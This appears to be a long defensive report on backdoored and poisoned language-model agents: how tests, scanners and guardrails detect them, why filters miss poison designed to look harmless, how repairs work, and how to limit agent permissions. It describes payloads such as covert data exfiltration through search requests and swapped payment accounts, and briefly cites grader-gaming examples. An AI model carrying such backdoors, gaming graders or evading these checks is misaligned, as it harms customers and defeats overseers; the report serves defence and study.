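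The researchers set these warning levels using the same few models they tested them on, with one benign training run at each size. They also didn't teach the benign models a harmless habit in place of the payload, and learning one might have changed the parameters just as much. The largest practical obstacle is finding out the training recipe. Fernhill knows nothing about how its French adapter's anonymous author trained it, and an attacker can publish a false description.

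Alignment benchmarks, which test for things like truthfulness and social bias, were no help. The researchers compared their poisoned and benign models on four:

| Benchmark, 8 billion parameters | Base model | Benign model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (false beliefs) | 67.0% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| XSTest (refusing harmless requests) | 78.3% | 84.0% | 86.4% |
| CrowS-Pairs (social stereotypes) | 42.4% | 35.4% | 33.0% |
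| BBQ (social bias in answers) | 93.2% | 92.3% | 84.6% |

On TruthfulQA, both fine-tuned models scored well below the base model, so someone who compared the poisoned model only with the base might mistake a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning for the effect of poison. On XSTest, the poisoned model did better than the benign one. Chance in training could explain the 7.7-point gap on BBQ, which was only 1.6 points in the smaller models. Benchmarks can miss this backdoor because they average a model's behaviour over ordinary questions, and the backdoor acts almost exclusively under its trigger.

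### Feeding outputs back as inputs

A tester who can only send text to a model and read its replies has fewer options. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tried a method for this situation. They sent an ordinary opening message, then used the model's reply as the next message, repeating this for up to ten steps. Each step was a separate request with no memory of the earlier ones. They expected the text to drift from the opening topic towards whatever the model had learned in fine-tuning.

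The researchers fine-tuned six open models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, on 2,000 short conversations. In 1,600 of these, the user asked for something malicious and the model replied with a label naming the type of attack. They then tested each model with 20 harmless opening messages, including a request for a joke and a question about making coffee.

Feeding a model's outputs back into it led to text labelled malicious in 23 of the 120 combinations of opening and backdoored model, and flagged five of the six models. Sending the same opening ten times did so in only one combination, and so flagged one model. That opening asked for help with lost credentials and was already close to the training examples. Feeding outputs back also flagged two of the 120 combinations that used the clean base models, both with the clean Llama model, because harmless text happened to mention surveillance.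 The backdoored Llama's only detection was also labelled surveillance and could be the same mistake, in which case the method found four of the six backdoored models.

Stopping after four steps kept all five flagged models and removed both false alarms. It also cut the maximum number of requests per model from 200 to 80. But the researchers chose this limit after seeing the results, so it needs checking on other models.

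The full records suggest that the loop exposes the fault because it puts the model's own words where a user's message would normally go, which leads the model to write what a user might say next. In this training data, 80% of user messages were triggers, so the model sometimes wrote a trigger itself and responded to it at the next step. Hasan and Hossain note that realistic attacks poison about 1% to 3% of the data, and that they did not test the method at those levels. The loop also failed to expose the fault in the Gemma model from any opening, and it depends on recognising a malicious reply. It takes at most 200 requests, so it is an easy first check, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety.

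### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester who could recover the trigger would need far fewer runs, but a malware scan won't find it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files, which such scans can find, from a rule the model has learned and stores in its parameters.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built Microsoft's scanner for the second problem. It relies on two observations about backdoored models. They tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and a trigger in the prompt produces unusual patterns in the output probabilities and in the attention heads, the parts of the model that control how much each word draws on the others. The Hacker News (2026) describes the scanner's three steps:

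1. It gets the model to produce text that it has memorised from training.
2. It picks out short pieces of that text that could be triggers.
3. It scores each piece by how strongly it produces the signs of a backdoor, and returns a ranked list.

The scanner works without knowing the trigger or the payload in advance and does no further training. It needs the model's files, so customers cannot use it on a model they reach only through a provider's service. According to AI News, it raised no false alarms on 13 benign models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it found a working trigger in most but not all of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code.

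The method assumes that the model will reproduce enough of the poison to reveal the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This was a hard case for a scanner that looks for fixed phrases, because the trigger was a manner of writing. A careful attacker might choose this sort of trigger.

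A near match to the trigger may be enough to set off some backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful responses. An attacker could train the model to ignore near matches, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives this as one reason the scanner may miss a trigger.

A high ranking for a candidate phrase is only a lead, so the tester should run the same tasks with and without the phrase, at the deployed settings, and count the forbidden actions in each case.

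### Choosing among the tests

Fernhill has the files for its base model and adapter, so it could start with the output loop, Microsoft's scanner and a high-temperature probe with imitation tools. It could then spend most of its budget on varied tasks at normal settings. A company using a hosted model may be limited to ordinary runs and the output loop.

| Method | Access needed | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
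|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs on varied tasks | The agent, imitation tools and a way to recognise the forbidden action | The agent takes that action under the tested conditions | Rates below about 3/n, and any trigger the test did not include |
| Forecast from the highest-risk requests | Many runs of each request, or the model's token probabilities | Harm is likely at a larger scale, even if the test saw none | Triggers and types of request missing from the sample |
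| High-temperature probe | Control of the temperature, usually through the model's files, and a way to recognise the payload | The model has learned an action that it normally withholds | Payloads the tester cannot recognise, and backdoors that leak too little |
| Comparison of parameters | The suspect's files, its base model and its training recipe | The suspect changed more than a benign model did | Backdoors that cause little change, and errors from a false or incomplete recipe |
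| Alignment benchmarks | The ability to ask the model questions | Its average behaviour is worse, possibly because of ordinary fine-tuning | Almost any backdoor with a specific trigger |
| Feeding outputs back as inputs | Text requests and replies, and a way to recognise a malicious reply | The model can drift into malicious output from a harmless opening, unless the checker has misread it | Lightly poisoned models, triggers in several parts of a prompt, and models that never drift |
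| Trigger reconstruction | The model's files | A phrase produces signs of a backdoor and deserves a direct test | Triggers that vary or depend on context, and poison the model does not reproduce |

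## Cleaning the data and repairing the model

Tests can show that an agent has a fault, but they do not remove it. A developer who finds a bad file before training can delete it. After training, deleting the file no longer helps, because its influence lies somewhere among the model's billions of parameters. Cleaning the data before training is therefore easier than repairing the model afterwards, although every cleaning method misses some kinds of poison.

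### Steps to take before training

Records of origin let a developer drop a whole source at once instead of judging thousands of examples one by one. They work best against an attacker who supplies the data. If Fernhill learns that one of its vendor's contractors was dishonest, it can use the worker numbers to find everything that person wrote. Records help less when an attacker has fooled a trusted source. Fernhill's own teacher agent made its 3,000 trajectories, so the records would list Fernhill as the origin even if hidden text on a supplier's site had caused some of the actions.

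The developer should also save a fixed copy of every file, record its hash, and train only on those copies. This defeats split-view poisoning. It also stops an insider from swapping a file between review and training, unless the insider can change the recorded hash too. A file that was already poisoned when its hash was recorded will still match.

Removing duplicates works against an attacker who posts the same text many times. Hu and colleagues avoided this weakness by varying their documents. They listed 20 technical fields, 500 topics in each field and 50 document styles, which gave 500,000 combinations, and had a language model write the texts.

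Near-duplicates can help reveal poisoned data. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned web-browsing data directly, they copied ordinary steps, added a trigger to the page in each copy and changed the action, but left the originals in the dataset. A reviewer could have found the poisoned copies by searching for nearly identical pages with different actions. An attacker who expected this search would leave out the originals.

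A developer cleaning an agent's training data should also review the actions in the trajectories. A program can list every tool call, address and file path, even when the surrounding conversation looks ordinary. The web agents in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments leaked data to an address the attacker chose, so a search for unapproved addresses should have found those steps. In one customer-service experiment, the agent leaked data through a tool that appeared to keep compliance records. To catch that leak, a reviewer would have had to ask why the tool needed a customer's home address.

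Reviewing actions also catches accidental faults, such as refunds issued without looking up the order, but it misses harmful actions that look like part of the job. It would not have helped against Hu and colleagues' attack, because they put the poison in web documents.

### What content filters catch

Content filters look for examples that seem wrong, and work well against crude poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on a published backdoor dataset whose trigger was an odd inserted word, and both caught every poisoned example. One compared word frequencies with those in ordinary data, and the other used a language model as a judge.

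The same kinds of filter failed against poison designed to look harmless. The researchers told a teacher model to admire a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it. Student models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the subject, even when they came from a different model family than the teacher. A judge that knew the target and the method flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Rewording every answer with another model weakened the effect but rarely removed it.

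This attack is probably less dangerous when the poisoned examples are mixed with clean data. The main experiments used only poisoned data, and success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. The attack changed opinions, but the researchers did not test it with harmful actions.

Some filters discard the examples that are hardest for a model to learn, on the assumption that these are more likely to be poisoned. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), discarding the hardest half of a dataset removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. The poison taught the model to refuse certain requests. The model was already able to refuse, which is probably why the poisoned examples were not especially hard to learn.

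Other filters compare doubtful data with examples verified as clean. *SAGE* (2026) reports that these filters need between 100 verified examples and a fifth of the training set, and that filters without such examples tend to discard a lot of good data. It also points out that investigations produce both confirmed poison and confirmed clean data, but existing defences use only one of the two. If Fernhill finds poisoned examples, it should keep them in a locked archive for testing future filters.

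### How existing screening tools performed

Boisvert and colleagues screened their poisoned data with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe content. Each cell of the table gives the detection rate (the share of poisoned examples flagged), followed by the false-alarm rate (the share of clean examples flagged).

| Guardrail | Web, direct poisoning | Web, environment poisoning | Customer service, direct poisoning | Customer service, environment poisoning |
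|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 69.3% / 0.0% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service data because those conversations normally contain addresses and card details. With 200 poisoned conversations among 4,000, AprielGuard would flag about 19 poisoned ones and 247 clean ones, so about one in 14 flagged conversations would be poisoned.

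AprielGuard did much better on the web recordings with injected instructions, but Boisvert and colleagues calculate that 372 of the 1,242 poisoned steps would remain (the 69.3% detection rate implies about 381). In their direct-poisoning test, 225 steps were enough to cause some leaks, although with a different trigger. A filter that misses too many poisoned steps can still alert developers to an attack. AprielGuard would have flagged more than 800 steps with almost no false alarms, and a developer who looked at a few of them could have searched for the same hidden text in the rest of the data.

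The researchers also ran guardrails while the finished agents worked, and stopped any task in which a guardrail flagged what the agent read or did. On the web tasks, this lowered the leak rate of a heavily poisoned model from 100% to 94% with LlamaFirewall and 95% with Granite Guardian. On the retail customer-service tasks, the rate stayed at 100% with both.

General-purpose models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family gave mixed results as judges of the agents' actions:

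| Judge | Web: detection / false alarms | Customer service: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% / 0.0% | 87.5% / 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% / 0.0% | 23.1% / 34.3% |

Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to context, since sending data to a server can be harmless or malicious depending on the user's goal. However, they told the judge to look for attempts to steal data on the web tasks and gave no such instruction on the customer-service tasks, so some of the failures may come from the instructions rather than the judges.

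The last test used Watch the Weights, which subtracts the base model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's and finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed them. It then measures how strongly the model's internal activity follows those directions on clean data to set a normal range, and flags any task that falls outside it. It detected 100% of the attacks on both benchmarks, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of the harmless web tasks. The researchers attribute these false alarms to a poor match between the clean data and the test tasks.

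### What 25 surviving documents could do

Suppose an attacker has planted 2,500 documents in a collection of 100,000, and the developer's filter has a recall of 99%, meaning that it removes 99% of the poisoned documents. It removes 2,475 of them and misses 25. If it also discards 5% of the clean documents, the developer loses 4,875 good ones, about two for every poisoned document removed.

In pretraining, 25 poisoned documents would probably be too few to have an effect. Souly and colleagues could not make models write gibberish with 100, and Hu and colleagues' command backdoor failed with 250. In fine-tuning, 25 examples might be plenty. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted for harmful requests predicts a success rate of about 73% with 25 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, and 66% in a set of 100,000. But a harder payload needs more examples. Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service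 agent leaked nothing with 40 poisoned trajectories in its training data.

In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), filtering removed 99.0% of the poison from a speech-command system's training data, but the 54 samples that remained were still too many, because a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate rise sharply.

A filter tends to miss the poisoned examples that look most ordinary, and these may be the most effective, as they were in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

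The 99% is an estimate. If the developer tested the filter on 100 known poisoned documents and it caught 99, a 95% interval for the share it misses runs from almost zero to 5.4%. At the upper end, 136 of the 2,500 documents would get through the filter. Even more could get through if the attacker's documents are harder to recognise than the ones in the test.

### Poison that looks harmless on its own

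A developer might check doubtful data by fine-tuning a spare model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that this check can miss poison. They adapted the subliminal learning experiment by telling a teacher model to answer only in German and having it write number lists for users with a particular first name. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same teacher had written without the German instruction for users with other names or none. A new student trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the chosen name, and never without it. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

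In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the better predictor. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model, in which the student shows a share L of the teacher's trait when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

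P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value of q ranges from 0, for clean data unlike the poison, to 1, for clean data of the same kind. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, L is 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 matching clean examples are added. With 25 poisoned examples, L stays below 2% however much clean data the developer adds. In the experiment, the student needed about 500 poisoned examples.

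Recordings of cheating had a similar, smaller effect. In these examples, an assistant exploited the way its work would be graded, under an instruction that told it only to pass the grader. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when given that instruction again. The rate was 15.7% for a model trained on a set of the same size in which 20% of the examples showed cheating and the rest were clean.

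These experiments used small models and poison that the researchers built themselves, but the results still suggest that developers should test doubtful data mixed with clean data of the same kind, as it would be in the real training run. Clarke and colleagues also propose removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing datasets. They have not tested this as a defence, but the effect disappeared when they deleted the names from every example in the German experiment.

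### Four ways to repair a model

Returning to an earlier version is the quickest repair, and it works if the developer saved that version before the poison entered. Fernhill could stop using its French adapter in minutes. A developer should choose the version by the date of the suspect data, not by the version's test results, because a backdoor may stay hidden until later fine-tuning, as in Hu and colleagues' models. Going back discards everything the agent has learned since, including fixes for other faults.

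Retraining without the suspect data is the most dependable repair when the developer knows which data to leave out. Hu and colleagues' unpoisoned models never produced the payload. Fernhill could afford to repeat its own fine-tuning, but not the pretraining of its base model. It would also have to discard any recordings or ratings that the poisoned model had produced, because training on them could reintroduce the fault.

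Fine-tuning on clean data takes fewer resources, but ordinary clean examples often leave a backdoor in place. In another test, Boisvert and colleagues trained an adapter for a heavily poisoned customer-service model on 500 or 1,000 clean examples. The model still leaked data in 100% of triggered cases.

A developer who knows the trigger can remove the behaviour by training the agent on examples in which the trigger appears and the agent carries on with the user's task. Researchers call this unlearning. *DUP* (2025) describes a version for developers who have the training data but don't know the trigger. The method searches the data for examples that produce unusual activity inside the model, then uses them to train an adapter that suppresses the behaviour. The adapter can't learn from poisoned examples that the search misses.

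A repair that works against one kind of attack may fail against another. Li and colleagues found that defences from one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from other stages.

### Planting a known backdoor and removing it

A company that downloads a model may have neither its training data nor the trigger for a backdoor hidden in it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a repair for this situation. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

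The experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, in a simulated workplace where agents handle files, email and bank accounts. A trigger could be the user's location, network address, language or formal style. The triggered actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. The poisoned examples also taught the model to write a fixed phrase when it detected the trigger, so the researchers could measure detection separately from the action. The second backdoor always had a different trigger and action from the original.

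They ran 115 experiments. In 15 of them, the second backdoor did not take hold. The other 100 ended like this after the planting step:

| Result for the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased: the original action had almost or entirely gone | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognised the old trigger, but no longer took the original action | 19 |
| Partial: the result met none of the other definitions | 10 |
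| Persisted: the original action remained common | 15 |

The figures 19, 10 and 15 are both counts and percentages because they come from exactly 100 experiments. The reported 56% excludes the 15 failed plantings. Including them, the share is 56 of 115, or 49%.

In the most worrying rerouted cases, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action, and in 8 of the 19 it did so at least half the time. The researchers also found this in some of the 56 backdoors they had counted as erased. Those models no longer wrote the recognition phrase but still took the new action in response to the old trigger, so some of the 56 were not safe.

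When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the original action never persisted. Triggers of the same type shared a recognition phrase, so the second backdoor may just have attached a new action to that phrase. A real attacker has no reason to teach the model such a phrase, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know which type of trigger to plant.

For the removal step, the researchers trained the model in 40 runs on examples that paired the planted trigger with a harmless response. The planted action disappeared in 37 runs and appeared in only 1% or 2% of triggered tests in the other three. The original action fell below 5% in 21 of the 22 runs that taught the model to ignore the planted trigger and continue the task, and in 14 of the 18 runs that taught it to mention the trigger and refuse the harmful action. Relatively few of the 40 runs involved an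 original backdoor that had fully persisted, so these results may overstate how well removal works on such backdoors.

Original backdoors were harder to erase when a model contained several of them. With two to four in one model, planting a new backdoor erased 28 of 78 original ones, or 36%. Removing the new backdoor then brought the original ones below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. When the researchers instead assumed the defender knew one original trigger and trained against it directly, 52 of the 60 other backdoors also fell below 5%.

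How well a backdoor survived planting also depended on which teacher model had supplied its training examples. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived and taught them again with examples from a different teacher. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting erased four of the five. The test was small, but it suggests that results from one attacker's data may not predict results from another's. All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, so planting may work differently on a backdoor learned during pretraining.

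### Why recognition can outlast the action

A backdoored model has to detect the trigger and then choose the harmful action. Unlearning usually rewards a different response, which the model can produce while still detecting the trigger. In the runs that taught refusal, the researchers checked three models for this. The planted action disappeared in all three, but the models still wrote their recognition phrase every time because the training examples included it.

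Huang and colleagues also looked inside one repaired model, using a method that estimates which words the activity at each layer makes more likely. When they gave the model the original trigger, it behaved normally and words for a normal response dominated the final layers, but traces of words associated with the backdoor remained. Nobody has shown whether later training could reconnect these traces to a harmful action, so a developer should repeat the tests after every further round of fine-tuning.

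### Checking that a repair worked

When an agent's behaviour varies, one clean run after a repair is weak evidence. The developer should run the same varied tasks before and after, with the trigger present and the deployed settings, and count every forbidden action. Each rate needs an interval to show how far chance could have moved it. For a rate p observed in n independent runs, a common choice is the 95% Wilson interval:

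(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

Suppose Fernhill has found a trigger that makes its agent send out customers' details. It repairs the model and runs 200 different tasks for each check:

| Check | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Old trigger: agent sends out customer data | 60, or 30% (24–37%) | 2, or 1% (0.3–3.6%) |
| Old trigger: agent pays a refund above £50 without approval | 0 (0–1.9%) | 48, or 24% (19–30%) |
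| No trigger: agent takes any forbidden action | 0 (0–1.9%) | 0 (0–1.9%) |
| No trigger: agent completes the task | 150, or 75% (69–80%) | 144, or 72% (65–78%) |

The leak rate has clearly fallen, since its two intervals are far apart, but the agent still leaked twice, so the backdoor is not completely gone. More seriously, the old trigger now causes unauthorised refunds (second row). If Fernhill had checked only for leaks, it would have put a dangerous agent back to work. The small drop in completed tasks could be due to chance.

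The test has to be large enough to detect the fault. An unrepaired model that produced its payload in only 0.07% of triggered runs would pass a test of 1,000 runs about half the time. A small test is not enough even when the rate was high before the repair. Some of Huang and colleagues' installation tests used only 16 tasks, and zero in 16 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

The tasks should also cover areas other than the one where the poison appeared. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a 7-billion-parameter model using only retail conversations, at a dose of 5%, and it leaked data in 82% of airline tasks that contained the trigger. Fernhill should test the exact model it plans to deploy, since another copy repaired the same way could behave differently.

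If Fernhill never finds the original trigger, it cannot fill in the first two rows of the table. It could plant a known backdoor, remove it and measure whether it had gone, but it could not directly measure whether the unknown one had gone too. It would have to treat the repaired model as possibly still poisoned.

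## Deciding how much freedom the agent may have

Even if Fernhill can't be sure that a repaired model is clean, it can choose what the agent is able to do. Delegated freedom means the tools, permissions and time an agent may use, and the choices it may make, without asking a person. This freedom largely determines how much damage a learned fault can cause.

### How freedom turns a fault into damage

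Suppose Fernhill uses two copies of the same poisoned model. One can only suggest replies to staff, while the other can read customer records, send email and pay refunds. If the poisoning has trained the model to send a customer's details to a stranger, an employee can reject the first copy's suggestion, but the second copy will already have sent the email.

Extra tools add risk mostly through their combinations. An agent can leak customer records only if it has both access to them and a way to send them out, such as email. Five tools make 10 pairs and ten tools make 45, so someone who approves tools one at a time can easily overlook a dangerous pair.

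Wider permissions make each harmful act larger. An agent that can export the whole customer database may leak every record, rather than one at a time. Longer runs give the agent more chances to read a trigger, and more time to act on it before anyone checks. With fewer approvals, more actions go ahead without anyone able to stop them. Some actions also can't be undone. Fernhill can delete a bad draft, and its bank may recover a wrong payment, but Fernhill can't take back a customer's address once a stranger has seen it.

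The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an imagined purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. An agent whose model contained a backdoor would have the same access.

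### A leak that needed two tools

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) studies an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a specialist assistant. People download it and connect it to two ordinary tools, one that looks up what the assistant has stored about the user and one that searches the web. When a question contains the trigger, the model looks up the stored information and sends it to the attacker's server in what appears to be a search request. It then answers the question helpfully.

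Each trigger was a combination of one to five everyday terms from the target's field, so victims would supply it by asking normal questions. The fields were livestreaming, care for people with Alzheimer's disease, and the study of AI. The researchers fine-tuned models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters on clean examples plus 2,500 poisoned ones per trigger. They tested each combination of model, field and trigger length with 1,000 questions containing the trigger, and used 5,000 general questions to measure false triggers. All the user data was invented.

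An attack counted as successful if the model looked up the stored information and then contacted the attacker's server. The rates are per question, averaged over three seeds, and the ranges are across models and fields.

| Terms in the trigger | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

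The false trigger rates come from general questions, most of which probably had nothing to do with the chosen fields, so people who work in those fields might set off the backdoor by accident more often. On a standard test of conversation, the poisoned models scored less than 1% below the originals.

Zhang and Pei also tried two security filters and seven programs that rank search results by relevance. None of them prevented the leak, because they examine search results and the data is stolen through the outgoing request. At least 98.8% of the replies from the attacker's server reached the model when they contained only relevant information, and 81% to 89% did when they subtly encouraged the user to reveal more.

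The researchers estimate that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of 10 personal details in five turns if the user kept answering, and about 2.6 if the conversation had a 50% chance of continuing at each turn. They calculated these figures from the single-turn rates and call them an upper bound. The estimates are rough, because their published formula gives at most about 6.5 details in the first case.

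This backdoor can do harm only if the model has both the memory tool, which gives it stored information to steal, and an outgoing connection to send that information through. Zhang and Pei therefore recommend controls on the tools. A company could allow connections only to approved addresses, limit how much data each tool sends, inspect outgoing requests for stored information, and stop a single run from both reading memory and contacting an arbitrary server without explicit permission. They did not test any of these measures, but the reasoning is sound because stolen data has to leave by some route.

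### A procedure for setting the limits

A company can compare possible limits by estimating how often harm would happen and what it would cost.

1. List every action the agent's tools allow, including ones nobody wants. A terminal counts as every command it will accept.
2. For each action, estimate the usual loss from one harmful use and the largest possible loss. Note whether anyone could undo it.
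3. Estimate the number of runs a year, the share that contain a trigger, and the chance of the payload when one does. If tests found no payload, use the upper bound from those tests instead of zero. Since the trigger is usually unknown, try several values, including a payload that appears every time.
4. Multiply these figures: expected yearly loss = runs × share with the trigger × chance of the payload × loss per harmful act.
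5. Consider the largest possible loss separately. If the company could not survive it, remove or cap the permission, however unlikely the loss seems.
6. Repeat the calculation with each control in place, and add what the control costs.
7. Start again whenever the model, its tools or its work changes.

### Drafting payments or sending them

Suppose Fernhill wants a second agent to pay its suppliers. The agent will handle 10,000 invoices a year, one per run. Suppose also that the model has a backdoor whose trigger appears in 1% of invoices, and that in 2% of those cases the agent replaces the supplier's account number with the attacker's. The expected number of wrong payments is:

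10,000 × 1% × 2% = 2 a year

If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^10,000, or about 86%.

Fernhill has 8,000 small invoices a year, averaging £250, and 2,000 large ones, averaging £8,000. If the trigger is equally common in both, Fernhill should expect to make 1.6 wrong small payments and 0.4 wrong large ones a year, and to lose £3,600.

An agent that only drafts payments would produce the same two wrong account numbers, but a clerk would have to approve each draft. Suppose each check takes two minutes, the clerk's time costs £20 an hour, and the checks catch 90% of wrong payments.

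| Arrangement | Expected wrong payments | Chance of at least one | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends every payment | 2 | 86% | £3,600 | £0 | £3,600 |
| Agent drafts every payment | 0.2 | 18% | £360 | £6,667 | £7,027 |
| Agent sends small payments and drafts large ones | 1.64 | 81% | £720 | £1,333 | £2,053 |

Checking every invoice costs more than it saves. Checking only the large ones costs the least overall, although Fernhill should then expect to lose a small payment in most years.

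The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the payload appeared every time the trigger did, Fernhill would make 100 wrong payments a year and lose £180,000, so checking every draft would clearly be worthwhile. If Fernhill thought there was only a 5% chance that the model had a backdoor, checking the large invoices would save an average of £144 a year, far less than it costs. The clerk would then have to catch enough false invoices and ordinary mistakes to make up the difference.

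The table also assumes that the agent changes only the account number. If the payload could also set the amount, one wrong payment might empty the account. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, give a similar example of an agent that is connected to a bank account to make shopping convenient and could drain it. Fernhill needs a cap on that loss, whatever the average loss is.

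### Narrow permissions

Narrow permissions stop an agent from doing things its job does not require. Fernhill could let the payment agent pay only accounts on an approved list of suppliers. This would block the account-number payload completely, as long as the agent can't edit the list. But an employee would have to approve each new supplier and each change of account, and some payments would arrive late.

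Narrow permissions fail as a control when the harmful action is part of the agent's job. A support agent has to be able to pay refunds, so narrow permissions will not stop it from paying one to the wrong customer. A permission can also be broader than it looks. SilentCall's payload uploaded passwords and keys to a widely used cloud storage service, and a rule that allowed connections to the whole service would not have blocked the upload.

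Agents also tend to accumulate permissions, because employees add one to fix an urgent problem and forget to remove it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend issuing temporary credentials for powerful actions and checking permission at every action, since an approval stored when the agent started may be out of date. They also recommend preventing agents from changing their own permissions.

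Software outside the model has to enforce a rule such as "never pay an unapproved account". As an instruction, the rule is only text for the model to read, and a backdoored model may not follow it. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST, the US standards institute, similarly separates what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try in its principles for agent identity.

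### Spending limits

A spending limit caps the loss even if nobody recognises the attack. If Fernhill's bank refuses any unapproved payment above £500, a payload that sets the payment amount can take at most £500 at a time. The drawback is that legitimate large payments must wait for a person to approve them.

An attacker who expects such a limit can split the theft into smaller payments. Fifty payments of £499 come to £24,950, so Fernhill also needs a daily limit on total payments. If it runs several copies of the agent, they should share that daily limit, because a trigger such as a date could affect them all at once.

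Limits can also apply to data, such as how many customer records an agent may open in an hour. They are less effective there because the damage doesn't rise steadily with the amount of data, and one password may let an attacker reach everything else.

### Isolation

An isolated agent runs on a separate machine or in a closed-off part of one, away from the company's main systems. If SilentCall ran on a machine with no passwords or keys, it would have nothing to steal. Isolation also stops a harmful command from damaging other systems, and it can protect the activity logs if the agent has no permission to change them.

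Isolation takes engineering time and makes the agent less useful. Someone has to copy in the files the agent needs and copy out the results. Those results can also carry flaws out of isolation. If a coding agent writes a flawed program on an isolated machine, and Fernhill approves the program and installs it on the company website, the flaw is now on the website despite the isolation.

Configuration mistakes are the other common weakness. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) for developers of highly capable agents. The agencies recommend machines that are used once and discarded, and a monitored gateway that permits connections only to approved addresses, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They also tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit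 mistakes in these barriers.

### Delayed and reversible actions

Fernhill could hold each payment for a day, move deleted files to a recovery folder for a month, and keep earlier versions of every record the agent edits. These measures suit faults that appear only sometimes, because nobody has to predict which run will go wrong. They use storage space and make customers wait longer for refunds.

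Delaying a payment helps only if someone is likely to notice a mistake before the delay ends. If Fernhill usually learns of a wrong payment when the supplier complains a month later, holding payments for a day will help very little. A short delay is more useful with an automatic comparison, such as a daily list of every payment whose account number differs from the supplier's previous one.

Fernhill should also test that it can reverse an agent's action before relying on being able to do so. An agent with permission to empty the recovery folder can make its own deletions permanent. Leaked information can't be taken back, so Fernhill should check messages before the agent sends them.

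### Human approval and habit

Human approval can stop harmful actions that no rule forbids, such as a refund that is within the limits but makes no sense given the customer's complaint. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. They want the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary.

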